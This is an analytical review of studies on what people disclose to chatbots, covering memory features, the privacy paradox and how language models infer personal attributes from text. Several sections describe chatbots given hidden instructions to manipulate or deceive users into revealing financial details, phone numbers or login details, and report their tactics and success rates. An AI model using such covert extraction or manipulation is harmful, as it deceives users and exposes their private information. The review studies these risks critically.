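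They also report that 6% of people responded to every request on the form, compared with over 80% for the chatbots. However, the chatbot figure is the average share of questions that people answered, not the share of people who answered every question.

An older study, *Tell Me About Yourself* (Xiao et al., 2019), made a fairer comparison. American video gamers answered the same questions in the same order, either on a web form or with a chatbot that acknowledged their answers and sometimes asked for more. When people introduced themselves, the chatbot, which predates large language models, elicited 45% more personal details, such as their age or hobbies, than the form did (an average of 5.16 compared with 3.57). People were also less likely to type nonsense throughout the survey with the chatbot (2.5% compared with 9%).

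Of the eligible people who opened the survey, 54% finished it with the chatbot and only 24% with the form. The two groups who finished may therefore have differed in other ways, so even this result needs some caution. Still, a chatbot's advantage looks much smaller when the form has the same questions and people have to answer them.

That advantage may arise partly because a conversation makes it easier to put an experience into words. About half of the participants in the survey by Jacobsen and colleagues said that the conversational format and follow-up questions helped them answer. Most also thought they would tell a chatbot and a human much the same things. In *Micro-narratives*, people who described bad experiences on social media found that a chatbot captured their feelings more accurately than a web form, even though they had more privacy concerns about the chatbot.

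### Going after a particular detail

A scammer or data broker may want one specific piece of information more than a long list of hobbies. *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that tried to obtain a chosen kind of information, such as financial or medical details, while helping people with study, work or everyday life. Six versions used manipulative tactics, ranging from moving gradually towards personal subjects to deception, and one of the six adapted its tactics to the user. A control version had the same hidden aim and was equally careful to seem unobtrusive, but used none of the tactics. The 84 participants, mostly Chinese university students, had nine conversations each. In a second set of conditions, the chatbots tried to obtain personal information of any kind.

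The manipulative versions obtained the kind of information they targeted in 61.7% of conversations, compared with 20.2% for the control, a 205.4% increase that Zhang and colleagues emphasise. But they also give the control's success rate as 32.7%, without explaining the difference, and use this figure when discussing each tactic separately. By that measure, the six versions succeeded 57% of the time on average, about 75% more often than the control. The adaptive version did best, at 73.3%.

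The groups were also tiny. If the 84 people were split evenly between seven versions and two kinds of aim, each group had six people, so one unusually open or guarded person could have changed the control's result considerably.

The control drew out some kind of personal information in 54.8% of conversations, and the manipulative versions did so in 97.3%. Because the control was also trying to collect personal information, its result is evidence that a chatbot with this aim can often succeed without special tactics, which fits the results for the direct version in the larger trial. The 54.8% figure should not be used as the rate for an ordinary assistant.

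Having a specific target mattered most for information that people normally guard, such as phone numbers and login details. Chatbots targeting this information obtained some in 43.7% of conversations, while those without a target never did. One student gave a phone number in exchange for study reminders from a service that didn't exist. Another participant refused to give a work password because company policy forbade it, and the chatbot went back to helping with the task.

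Zhang and colleagues conclude that users rated the manipulative chatbot as more empathetic and trustworthy, but their evidence for this is thin. They had no rating scale for empathy and relied on open comments, in which people described some of the manipulative versions as polite, patient or warm. A few people found the adaptive version impersonal, even though it was the most successful. Participants did rate the adaptive version as more trustworthy than the control when it had no particular target, but not when it targeted something specific.

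The evidence better supports the conclusion that the adaptive version's manipulation didn't reduce people's trust in it. Participants often assumed that the chatbot was asking personal questions to help them, and one found it hard to refuse because it seemed so enthusiastic. Participants said afterwards that they had used their real information, but the researchers didn't check, and the lies in the larger trial are a reason to doubt this.

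### What carries over to ordinary assistants

An ordinary assistant can be as warm and curious as the reciprocal chatbot without a hidden aim. Users can't see the system prompt, so a kind remark followed by a question should draw out much the same answer whatever the reason for asking. The main difference is that the reciprocal chatbot keeps asking about details such as age and income, which an assistant helping with a letter has no reason to do.

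Neither study directly tested how much personal information warmth alone brings out. The reciprocal chatbot combined sympathy, stories, promises of confidentiality and constant questions, so it is unclear which of these mattered. Researchers could measure the effect of warmth by testing a chatbot with the same manner but no instruction to collect data. Tran and colleagues' experiment with a robot suggests that warmth might add little depth to what people disclose.

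People might well be more guarded if they knew that a chatbot was collecting their details. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra was less persuasive when people had seen its instructions, including the one to conceal its goal, though that experiment was about changing opinions. Warning people is one of several possible defences.

The larger trial also makes ordinary chatbots look more harmless than they are. Its ordinary chatbot collected almost no personal data, while Karnam and colleagues found such data in 35% of real ChatGPT conversations. The trial's participants were paid to chat, and most probably had no medical result to interpret or job application to finish. Real users bring such tasks to chatbots, so the gap between a malicious chatbot and an ordinary one is likely to be narrower in everyday use. It may be narrower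 still with assistants that end every reply with a question.

Payment and the setting could affect the results in either direction. People may tell a university's chatbot more because they trust researchers, or less because they gain nothing by being open. Zhan and colleagues asked participants whether they would share the same information with a commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT, and the answers were similar for the malicious and ordinary versions. This offers some reassurance, but it relies on what participants said they would do.

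The models in the trial are also old and mostly small. A current model would probably follow its instructions more consistently than Mistral 7B did and ask questions less clumsily than Llama 3 70B did. Zhang and colleagues say that their attack works equally well with small models, but GPT-4o wrote every reply in their study, and the smaller models only helped to plan them. The evidence that a small model can extract personal details on its own comes from the larger trial.

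A malicious chatbot is more likely to come from an unknown operator than from a major AI company. Anyone can publish a chatbot with their own system prompt, and Zhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's store alone had more than three million custom versions of ChatGPT.

Both studies used short conversations, so they can't show whether people grow more suspicious or more trusting over time. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) followed 22 people who exchanged messages with two partners for a week. Participants believed both partners were human, but one was a language model, and they trusted it more. When each partner asked them to install a harmless app, 46% agreed for the model and 18% for the human. This suggests that trust in a language model can last through a week of daily contact, but the study didn't measure disclosure, and people may behave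 differently when they know they are talking to a chatbot.

A short session may still be long enough to collect the basic facts. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed people who had worked in romance scams, many of them victims of trafficking. One said workers had to learn a target's name, age, job and family background in the first few conversations, so their team could decide whether to continue. The weeks they then spent building trust were mainly for getting money.

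## What changes when the chatbot remembers earlier conversations?

People probably tell a chatbot somewhat more if it remembers earlier conversations. In the best experiment so far, though, memory seemed to increase only the number of things people disclosed, and they did not find the conversations more intimate. It is more certain that memory increases people's exposure, because a detail they mention once can come up weeks later in a conversation about something else.

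### How memory works

A conversation doesn't normally change the language model behind a chatbot, so the model starts each session with no information about the user. Memory is a product feature in which software outside the model saves information from each session and later adds it to the context window, the text the model can draw on when it writes a reply. The context window also contains the system prompt and the current conversation.

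Published experiments have given chatbots memory in several ways. In the simplest, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025, *How AI Companionship Develops*) stored each participant's chats and gave them to the model as background from the second session onwards. This works for a few short chats, but a year of daily use could easily produce more text than a model can read at once.

A summary takes up less space than the conversations themselves. At the end of each day in *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind experiment, software summarised all of a person's sessions so far, and the researchers put the summary in the next day's system prompt.

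Retrieval is more selective. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) used a voice agent called InteLLA, with software that searched the user's earlier conversations at every turn and passed relevant fragments to the model. Searches like this usually represent the meaning of each fragment as a list of numbers and pick the fragments closest to the new message. InteLLA also saved a summary of each session and opened the next one with a remark about something the user had said before.

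By 2025, ChatGPT could remember earlier sessions but also offered a "temporary chat" that it did not remember afterwards, as Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) note in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*. Users can also enter facts about themselves through ChatGPT's custom instructions or Gemini's personal context, and some assistants can draw on data from other apps. A chatbot may therefore bring up something that the user never mentioned in a conversation.

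What users can see and delete depends partly on how the chatbot remembers. If a product keeps a list of facts or a summary, it can let users view and edit it. Retrieval is harder to inspect because the software chooses new fragments at every turn, so no fixed list shows what the model will be given next. A summary is also a separate text from the conversation it came from, so deleting the conversation removes the summary only if the product is designed to delete both. A temporary chat avoids these problems, but users have to choose it before they confide anything, and people who start by asking for help with an email and end up talking about their private life won't have planned to confide.

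### When an old detail returns

Suppose the invented woman who wanted to start work later in the day was using a chatbot with memory. After the session, it might record that she looks after her mother, that she has been taking antidepressants since March and that her husband doesn't know. A month later, while she and her husband are planning an anniversary dinner together, she asks the chatbot to suggest wines. It recommends alcohol-free ones because of her antidepressants.

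The detail was accurate and relevant, and a pharmacist might have given the same advice. But she had mentioned the prescription to explain how she was coping, and the reply revealed it to the person she was keeping it from. Under contextual integrity, a view of privacy associated with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, passing on information breaches privacy when it violates the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. By that standard, the reply would be a breach even if nobody outside the family saw the record.

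Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed eight users of companion chatbots and assistants about real experiences with chatbot memory, most of them mild. One user had deliberately started a new conversation and did not want an earlier personal problem brought into it. Another was happily singing karaoke when her companion chatbot asked if she was okay, because she had been feeling low two days before. A third wanted an iced drink, but the chatbot gave a reminder not to have anything cold, based on a preference that no longer applied.

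The same interviewees liked being remembered when it suited the moment. One praised the question "Has the jasmine batch you made last time dried yet?" because it followed up on a shared activity without drawing attention to the chatbot's memory. Such a question, which a chatbot without memory could not have asked, is also effective at eliciting disclosure because it asks about a particular event, as an idiographic probe does.

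### Does memory make people disclose more?

*Tailored to you* is the strongest test of memory's effects because it randomly assigned people to chatbots with and without memory. The 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another group's had a profile based on a survey participants had filled in beforehand, and a control group's started afresh each day.

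The researchers measured both what participants felt they had disclosed and what they had typed. After every session, participants rated how intimate or deep it had been. At the end, they also rated how much they had discussed subjects such as their deepest feelings and things they felt guilty about. To measure disclosure in the messages, the researchers used a language model to split them into single statements and count the ones that revealed a feeling, an opinion, an experience or a fact about the person.

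Memory made no difference to the ratings. All three groups rated their conversations about 0.11 points deeper each day on a seven-point scale. The counts rose faster with memory, by about 0.25 per session compared with 0.16 in the control group. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.011), but it came from an exploratory analysis with no correction for the number of tests, so it needs repeating. Averaged over the five days, the count was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.052).

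The researchers suggest that people may have shared more with the memory chatbot without feeling that the conversations were more intimate. This may not be contradictory, since people could have said more things of about the same depth. The extra disclosures seem to have been almost entirely opinions and personal experiences, and an opinion about how friends should behave counts as much as an admission of guilt.

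The conversation topics may also explain some of the rise in all three groups. The first topic on the list is what makes a healthy relationship, and the third is a person who drains the participant's energy. If everyone followed that order, later conversations would have called for more personal answers anyway.

Repeated use seems to affect what people consider acceptable more than memory does. After the five days, participants rated sharing intimate information with AI 0.74 points more acceptable, but asking it for advice only 0.17 points more acceptable. The increase for intimate information was similar with and without memory. Since everyone in the study used a chatbot, we can't tell how much of this change came from the conversations and how much from answering the same questions twice.

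Sumida and colleagues looked more closely at how people react to being remembered. They had 24 university students talk to InteLLA for about five minutes a day over ten days and rate each session on seven-point scales. The students' comfort with discussing personal matters and a wide range of topics rose by 0.08 points per session, or about 0.7 over the study. Familiarity, enjoyment and the feeling of being remembered did not reliably increase.

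When a student felt more remembered than usual in one session, they tended to feel more comfortable disclosing in the next. Each extra point of perceived memory predicted 0.17 more points of comfort, after accounting for how comfortable the student already was. The influence seemed to run both ways, since students who were more comfortable in one session also felt more remembered in the next. InteLLA had the same memory system for everyone, so these are differences in how students experienced it, and the study can't show what would have happened without memory.

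The measure of perceived memory also averaged a rating of whether InteLLA remembered past conversations with a rating of whether it understood the student. In Reis and Shaver's model of intimacy, feeling understood encourages closeness whether or not the listener remembers anything, so the understanding rating could be responsible for the result. The outcome was also how comfortable people felt about disclosing, rather than what they disclosed.

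A chatbot can damage its relationship with users by forgetting things they expect it to remember. One student said that InteLLA forgot their cat's name and asked the same questions again. After that, the student stopped trying to build a relationship and treated the sessions as speaking practice. The researchers identified 18 sharp drops in students' comfort with disclosing, but students returned to their earlier level after 13 of them.

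Hwang and colleagues studied people who already had a companion on Replika or Character.AI. Once a week for four weeks, 110 of them talked to a generic chatbot that had access to their earlier chats with it. After the first session, they rated their disclosures to the generic chatbot as 0.96 points less deep than those to their own companion. The gap grew to 1.01 points in the second week, then narrowed to 0.80 in the third and 0.54 in the fourth, although one of the paper's tables labels this measure as having "diverged over time".

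That is quick progress for four conversations, but it is hard to say how much memory contributed, because every participant's chatbot had it and all the participants were already used to confiding in a machine. Their ratings of their own companion chatbots strongly predicted their ratings of the new one, so they may have confided in it out of habit.

### Why being forgotten can also help

Cox and colleagues tested the opposite possibility, that people open up to a listener who will forget them. They recruited 127 Americans for two short chats about a day apart. The chatbot introduced itself to half of them as a friendly companion that would remember them and get to know them. It told the others that it was a friendly stranger that would remember nothing, which would help it avoid judging them. In one chat it asked about feelings, including loneliness and broken relationships, and in the other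 it asked for facts about tastes and hobbies, such as music and cooking. Half of the participants discussed feelings first, and the rest started with facts.

Participants rated how comfortable they were disclosing on a seven-point scale:

| Session | Subject | "Stranger" | "Familiar" companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Feelings | 5.92 | 5.20 |
| First | Facts | 5.66 | 5.88 |
| Second | Feelings | 6.04 | 5.87 |
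| Second | Facts | 6.11 | 5.69 |

The stranger had a significant advantage only when it asked about feelings in the first session. Neither chatbot had anything to remember at that point, so the difference must come from how they introduced themselves. Only the stranger promised not to judge, so the introductions differed in more than memory. People who began with facts were about equally comfortable discussing feelings with either chatbot the next day, and they enjoyed that conversation more with the familiar one (5.70 compared with 4.77). One participant in this group said that starting with safe topics such as books and music made them more willing to open up.

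This experiment also measured comfort more than disclosure. People wrote an average of 84 words to the stranger and 71 to the companion, but the difference was not significant. The researchers chose not to read the messages, but they stored all of them, including those sent to the stranger, which had said it would forget. An honest description of what a chatbot can recall can therefore give a false impression of what its operator keeps.

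In social penetration theory, people weigh the benefits of disclosure against its drawbacks. Being remembered can encourage openness by increasing the benefits, and being forgotten can do so by reducing the drawbacks. When a chatbot remembers, users don't have to explain their situation again, the advice can take it into account, and a question about last week's appointment suggests that somebody was listening. *Tailored to you* cites an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues in which access to past chats made people see a chatbot more as a friend than as a tool.

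Disclosure has fewer drawbacks when the chatbot forgets. If nothing carries over, today's confession can't affect how the chatbot treats the user tomorrow or come up while somebody else is looking at the screen. Some people who talked to the familiar chatbot seem to have had such risks in mind. One kept some answers about relationships vague, and another left out names and anything identifiable.

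Whether a chatbot's memory helps probably depends on what someone wants to say. A person caring for a sick parent has a problem that lasts for months, so a chatbot that knows the background is more useful to them. Someone who wants to admit to an affair once and never discuss it again may be better off with a chatbot that doesn't remember. The order of topics also seems to matter. When a chatbot promises to remember everything, answering a question about loneliness takes a lot of trust if it comes first, but less if the user has already spent a session talking about films.

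### Does disclosure keep rising?

The studies mostly show that disclosure, or comfort with it, increases over days and weeks. It is much less clear whether this continues for months. In the best-known early study, Skjuve and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 Replika users over 12 weeks. Relationships with the chatbot formed gradually, mostly as social penetration theory predicts, but users began to confide at different times.

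*A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human-Chatbot Relationships* (2023) followed 28 people for 12 weeks. Their conversations ranged from emotional problems to everyday activities, but the range could narrow as the relationship matured. Depth developed in at least four ways, depending on the perceived rewards and drawbacks. Breadth can therefore fall while depth rises, and an average across users may describe hardly any of them. People also experienced some conversations about daily activities, or even fantasy, as intimate, and software that counts diagnoses and addresses would miss these.

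Chat histories from ordinary use suggest that disclosure plateaus. The people Zaman and Garimella studied disclosed at a nearly steady pace, and heavier use could explain the monthly rise in Karnam and colleagues' data. Disclosure most likely rises over the first few sessions and then levels off, with some users of companion chatbots covering fewer subjects over time. This conclusion is tentative because it combines studies of different products that measured different things, and none tracked how intimate the same people's messages were over many months.

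Dropout probably makes the early rise look larger than it is, since uncomfortable people tend to leave. Of the 110 people who began Hwang and colleagues' four-week study, 26 dropped out. If those 26 would have rated their disclosures one point lower than the others did, losing them would raise the average by 0.24 points, more than half of the 0.42-point improvement between the first and fourth weeks. The researchers' statistical model reduces this problem by allowing for differences between individuals, but no model can recover how the people who left would have felt in week four.

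*Tailored to you* is less vulnerable to this. Of those who finished the first session, 9.75% dropped out, at similar rates in all three groups, so dropout is unlikely to explain the difference between memory and no memory. The student whose cat's name InteLLA forgot was in a study and kept attending, but someone using an app at home might delete it, and a sample of long-term users would not include them.

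Donated chat histories have a similar bias. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, a study of Character.AI users, found that people who disclosed more readily to chatbots were more likely to donate their conversations, as were people who had used Character.AI for longer. Donated histories therefore probably exaggerate how open a typical long-term user is.

To find out when disclosure levels off, researchers would need frequent messages from many people over a longer period. Experiments on that scale are possible. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week randomised trial on loneliness and contact with other people. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, or about eleven per person per day. A trial of the same size that randomly switched memory on or off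 could show both how disclosure changes over time and whether memory affects that pattern.

Exposure can keep growing even if the rate of disclosure levels off. Suppose someone reveals two new details a week. Without memory, the chatbot has about two details to work with each week, but if it remembers everything, it will have about a hundred by the end of the year. Many of these will be quasi-identifiers, such as a job title mentioned in March and a town mentioned in August, which may identify the person when combined.

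## Do users know how much they have revealed?

Users probably don't fully know how much they have revealed. There is little direct evidence on whether people tell chatbots more than they intended, but they seem to be poor at judging what a reader could work out from what they typed.

"More than they intended" could mean that people regret a disclosure afterwards, that they say more than they had planned to, or that they would take something back if it were pointed out to them. Each of these needs its own test, and each test can mislead. People can regret something they said deliberately, for example because it led to bad advice. They can also depart from a plan for good reasons, as when someone who came for help with a letter decides to talk about their marriage instead. Showing people their own messages and offering to delete parts is probably the best test, but the offer itself suggests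 that something is wrong. Researchers could allow for this by making everyone the same offer and highlighting the personal details for only half of them.

Research on regret has mostly looked at social media. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, cite a study of Facebook users who posted in an emotional state and regretted it after a public dispute or a revealed secret. Such regrets depend on an audience, which chatbot users don't have, so they may have no reason for regret until other people see the conversation. Search engines exposed some conversations this way by indexing the shared links that Mollaeefar and colleagues later studied, and users' complaints led the platforms to start removing the links from search results. But those users may have regretted creating a link rather than confiding in the chatbot.

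Participants in the experiment by Ive and colleagues gave more information in a chat window than in an online form, whatever the topic. This hints at unplanned disclosure, since people are unlikely to have planned to be more open in one than in the other. They may still have been happy with what they said.

### What users know about their own conversations

Zhang, Yao and colleagues studied users as well as 200 ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to March 2023, which people had shared through a browser extension. They favoured conversations in which software had detected many identifying details, and confirmed such details in 106 of them. Some users revealed more and more as they refined a request, sometimes because of what ChatGPT said. One user asked it to act as a therapist and responded to its advice with increasingly specific details. Another wanted help with some code and left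 two phone numbers in it that the task didn't require. The phone numbers are more likely to have been shared by accident, since the person in the therapy conversation may have wanted to go into detail.

The researchers also interviewed 19 chatbot users in the summer of 2023. Only three brought up memorisation, the risk that a model trained on users' conversations will repeat parts of them to other people. The interviewers explained it to the other 16. Four of them became more concerned, and three of the four said they might change what they share. This is close to a test of how users react when shown how much they have revealed, but the interviewers pointed out a risk, not the contents of people's own messages.

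One of the 12 who remained unconcerned used a chatbot for therapy and casual conversation. He had shared many memories of his late brother because it kept asking. "He wanted to know everything," he said of the chatbot. Zhang, Yao and colleagues grouped him with people who thought they had shared nothing sensitive, or nothing that anyone could trace to them. He may have lost track of how much he had said, or he may not have considered his grief a secret.

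Surveys cover more people but have trouble with this kind of case. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 British adults for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of the 906, 53.8% did not know that companies could use what they typed to improve a model, and 76.5% were unsure whether they could opt out.

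Many respondents described themselves as careful. Among those who used chatbots in their free time, 37% said they entered no sensitive information, while 26% said they never edited it out. More than nine in ten of those who used chatbots at work said they had never entered a password, bank details or a passport number into one at work. But the survey's list of sensitive data consisted largely of identifiers and login details. Grosse and Ebert point out that someone who asks a chatbot what to do about their depression may not think of this as sharing sensitive information. People who don't realize how much they reveal will therefore underreport it.

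In donated chat histories, Karnam and colleagues found that by the middle of 2024, more than 90% of the ChatGPT users they studied revealed something personal in a given month. The two results don't contradict each other, because "personal" is a broader category than "sensitive", but people's own reports are clearly a poor substitute for reading their messages.

### The privacy paradox

People often say they value their privacy but give away personal information for very little in return, which researchers call the privacy paradox. In a study by Ive and colleagues, participants could name two privacy risks on average, but only 24% did anything to protect themselves when talking to chatbots.

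People can also be inconsistent about what they say they would accept. According to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), most people would not let a chatbot see their email, search history or device data in exchange for more personalised answers. They would not hand over personal data even for a subscription worth $200 a month. But they would let it use their chat history for personalisation, which can include the same kinds of information, since people paste emails into chatbots and ask them questions they might otherwise type into a search engine. They may be judging how private information is by where they keep it.

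In *AI is from the devil*, Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025) surveyed 422 people. Of these, 138 used only online chatbots, and another 122 also ran a model on their own computers, where no company receives the conversation. About half of the second group gave privacy as a reason for running their own model. Yet they told online chatbots more than the first group did. Only 20% had never shared anything about their mental health with an online chatbot, compared with 54% of the first group.

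Zufferey and colleagues suggest that the privacy paradox could explain this, but the comparison is between groups, and the people who cited privacy may not be the ones who shared the most. More than 70% of those who ran their own models also used online chatbots every day, compared with about 42% of the others, so they had more opportunities to mention any given subject.

The same survey included 121 people who did not use chatbots. Three-quarters of them would be at least moderately worried about a chatbot service having data on their physical health, compared with fewer than half of users. Worry may keep some people away from chatbots, but of the non-users who explained their choice, only about one in ten mentioned a lack of trust, and most said they had no need or opportunity to use one. Using chatbots might also make people less worried, but a single survey can't show whether it does.

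The main objection to the paradox is that people may be making a reasonable trade. Somebody can value privacy and still decide that good advice about a diagnosis is worth more. Eight of the 19 people Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed accepted the risks for the benefits, and one pointed out that ChatGPT couldn't improve her CV without seeing what was in it. Five avoided some tasks altogether, and 15 had at some point removed or falsified details or asked only general questions. The participants in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025), who had experience of depression, knew that companies might use or sell their data and reworded their questions to reveal less. All these people seem to have been weighing the risks against the benefits, so their behaviour isn't paradoxical.

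However, people can judge whether a trade is fair only if they know what they are giving up. The interviewee who called it "a fair game" used ChatGPT every day and had given it detailed medical results. He had only a vague idea of how it produced its answers, thought it used his messages only to judge whether those answers were good, and had not heard that he could opt out of training. He might well have made the same choice if he had known all this. Most of the people who learned about memorisation during the interviews were no more worried than before, which gives some support to the idea that ignorance isn't the main reason people confide.

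Nine interviewees were more resigned, arguing that using a chatbot added little risk because their data was already on social media or in government databases. This is reasonable for a name or a home town, but not for something they have told only the chatbot.

Sharing information in exchange for a chatbot's help can also affect people who never agreed to it, and even a well-informed user can't accept that risk for them. One interviewee had uploaded research data that included other people's full names and personal experiences, but she was uncomfortable with someone else sharing hers.

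### What people reveal without stating it

Users reveal what a reader could infer from their messages as well as what they type. This weakens the argument that people are making a reasonable trade, because they can't weigh the risk of revealing something if they don't realise they are revealing it.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) started this line of research on language models. In one of its examples, someone complains online about an intersection where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where this unusual manoeuvre is common. The writer has not mentioned a city and did not mean to reveal one.

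The researchers collected comments from 520 Reddit profiles and read them for eight attributes: age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then asked nine language models to infer the same attributes. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. After a commercial tool removed places, names, dates and similar details, GPT-4 still guessed location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%, because clues like slang and local habits remained.

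These percentages cover only attributes that the researchers had found themselves and were fairly sure of. That was 1,066 of a possible 4,160, or about a quarter, even though they had chosen forums where people were likely to reveal such things. GPT-4 could therefore read a profile nearly as well as a careful person with a search engine, but its 85% accuracy doesn't extend to every fact about anybody who posts online. The greater change was that profiling strangers in bulk became practical, as the researchers estimate that the models needed a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that people did.

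Researchers simulated a chatbot with secret instructions to find out where a user lived, their age and their sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were told not to reveal any of this. The chatbot's first guesses were still right 59% of the time.

In *Beyond PII* (short for "personally identifiable information"), Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can anticipate what a language model could infer about a writer from a text. They showed 240 American adults four short texts each. A language model could infer one of eight personal attributes from each text, and participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of the eight. They recognised the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with the 40% that the researchers calculated for random answers. Participants did best on location and worst on occupation, which they recognised in about a fifth of cases.

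The 40% benchmark is rather low because it counts every neutral answer as a miss. Someone who flipped a coin between "likely" and "unlikely" would score 50%. But participants were somewhat able to tell which attributes a model could infer, though not reliably. A second score, which also gave credit for ruling out the seven attributes that a model couldn't infer, implies that they ruled those out about 68% of the time. They therefore chose "likely" for at most about 32% of those seven, compared with 48% of the attributes that a model could infer.

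The researchers then told participants which attribute the text revealed and asked them to rewrite the text. Only 28% of their rewrites prevented the inference, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Participants usually changed the wording but left the clue in place. For example, one text mentioned people's respect for the author "driving them around", which suggested that the author was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which suggests the same job. Making a detail vaguer or more general worked better than paraphrasing it.

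These results may not apply exactly to people's own conversations, because a computer generated the texts and participants had no stake in them. Participants also knew that the texts contained clues. Someone typing about a bad day at work isn't looking for clues and would probably notice fewer.

### Simulated conversations about mental health

Synthia Wang, who led that experiment, also led *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much a whole conversation reveals about the user. To check a model's guesses, the researchers needed conversations by people whose characteristics they already knew. Collecting these from real people would have created the privacy problem they wanted to study, so they simulated the conversations.

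The study used 240 profiles from a large American health survey, with equal numbers of people in low, moderate and serious distress. Each profile contained 21 attributes, from age and occupation to depression and counselling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the person in the profile, with instructions to speak casually, treat personal information as private and deflect questions that seemed too sensitive. GPT-5.4 played an ordinary chatbot without access to the profile. Afterwards, GPT-5.4 read the conversation and made as many as three guesses for each attribute.

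It found enough evidence to guess roughly 43% of the attributes, or nine per conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Counting the attributes it didn't guess, it recovered 33% of a whole profile with one guess per attribute and 41% with three. In the most extreme case, it recovered 15 of the 21 attributes, which described a 43-year-old married mother who worked in a hospital, had anxiety and depression, and had recently stopped going to counselling.

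Of the 240 conversations, 239 exposed at least one of six sensitive mental health attributes, and 108 exposed all six. But an attribute counted as exposed if any of three guesses was right. Three different guesses would always include the right answer for level of distress, which has only three possible values, and for whether somebody is having counselling, if that is a yes-or-no question, as it seems to be. By a stricter measure, the first guess about the person's mental health conditions was right in about 92% of conversations. That is still very high, though hardly surprising in conversations about mental health.

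The study also doesn't separate what the simulated users said outright from what the model inferred. Wang, Keedy and colleagues emphasise this distinction, but they counted an attribute as disclosed whenever the model found evidence for it. They also don't report how accurate the model would have been if it had always guessed the most common answer. For example, its first guess about sexual orientation was right 93% of the time, but always guessing "straight" might also have scored well because most people are straight.

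The number of attributes the model could guess rose only slightly with the number of messages (a correlation of 0.20), which explains about 4% of the variation. Explicit disclosures also rise with conversation length in Mollaeefar and colleagues' data, but there are good reasons for exposure to rise more slowly.

A person has only one age and one marital status, so mentioning them again adds to a count of disclosures but not to a list of attributes. Suppose that each message reveals one of ten attributes at random. Ten messages reveal about 6.5 different attributes on average, while twenty reveal only about 8.8, despite containing twice as many disclosures. The subject of a conversation can also reveal the most sensitive attributes almost immediately, as when someone asks for help with depression. The simulated conversations also varied much less in length than those in the other study. Most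 had between 9 and 15 user messages, whereas the long conversations in the other study had more than 15,000 characters of user text.

### What simulated users can't show

Wang, Keedy and colleagues compared their conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions. The model found evidence for almost the same number of attributes in both, 9.03 on average in the simulated conversations and 9.11 in the real ones. The totals match only because the simulated users revealed too much of some things and too little of others. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model found evidence for each attribute:

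| Attribute | Simulated conversations | Real counselling |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 98% | 58% |
| Level of depression | 86% | 27% |
| Age | 47% | 88% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% |
| Education | 28% | 60% |
| Region | 0.4% | 12% |

The results for sensitive attributes are therefore probably too high. But real people seem to reveal more of the background details that help identify them, such as their age and where they live.

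The counselling transcripts are an imperfect standard too, because the clients were talking to human counsellors, who may ask different questions from a chatbot. The transcripts also came without client profiles, so the researchers couldn't check the model's guesses about real people. Its accuracy on simulated people may overstate how well it would do on real ones, who are less predictable. A language model that plays a 43-year-old hospital worker may rely on stereotypes that another language model easily recognises.

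Simulated users are an even weaker guide to how exposure varies between people. The researchers found almost the same exposure at all three levels of distress and concluded that the risk is not limited to the most vulnerable users. But every simulated user had the same instructions about what to keep private. Real people in serious distress might be much more or much less open than others.

The study's main limitation is that its users were simulated, so they had no intentions and couldn't regret anything. It is evidence of what a model could learn from conversations like these, but not of whether real people would have minded or known how much they were revealing.

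### How four ordinary details can identify one person

The profile of the hospital worker is intimate, but it probably wouldn't identify her, because thousands of Americans could match it. Identification depends on how rare a combination of details is, but people tend to judge each detail separately. One of Zhang, Yao and colleagues' interviewees didn't mind telling ChatGPT which city she lived in because it was "like, saying I live on the earth", which is reasonable if the city is considered alone.

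Suppose that a nurse lives in a country of 50 million people. Over several conversations, she mentions her town, her job, that she is in her forties, and that she has a rare illness. All the numbers here are invented:

| Detail | How common it is | People who match it alone | People who match it and all the details above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | 1 in 500 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Is a nurse | 1 in 50 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
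| Is in their forties | 1 in 5 | 10,000,000 | 400 |
| Has the illness | 1 in 4,000 | 12,500 | 0.1 |

Each detail on its own matches at least 12,500 people. The expected number of people other than the nurse who match all of them is about 0.1, so the chance that she is the only match is about 90%.

The calculation assumes that the details are independent, meaning that each is equally common whatever the others are, but real details are often related. If the illness were five times as common among people in their forties as in the whole population, the expected number of other matches would be 0.5, and the chance that she is the only match would fall to about 61%. If the illness usually made nursing impossible, she would be even easier to single out.

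Even if the details fit only one person, someone would need other information to compare them with to find that person's name, such as a staff list, a patient group's website or an acquaintance's memory. Staab and colleagues mention American voter records, and cite research by Latanya Sweeney in which a few attributes such as location, gender and date of birth were enough to single out half of the US population.

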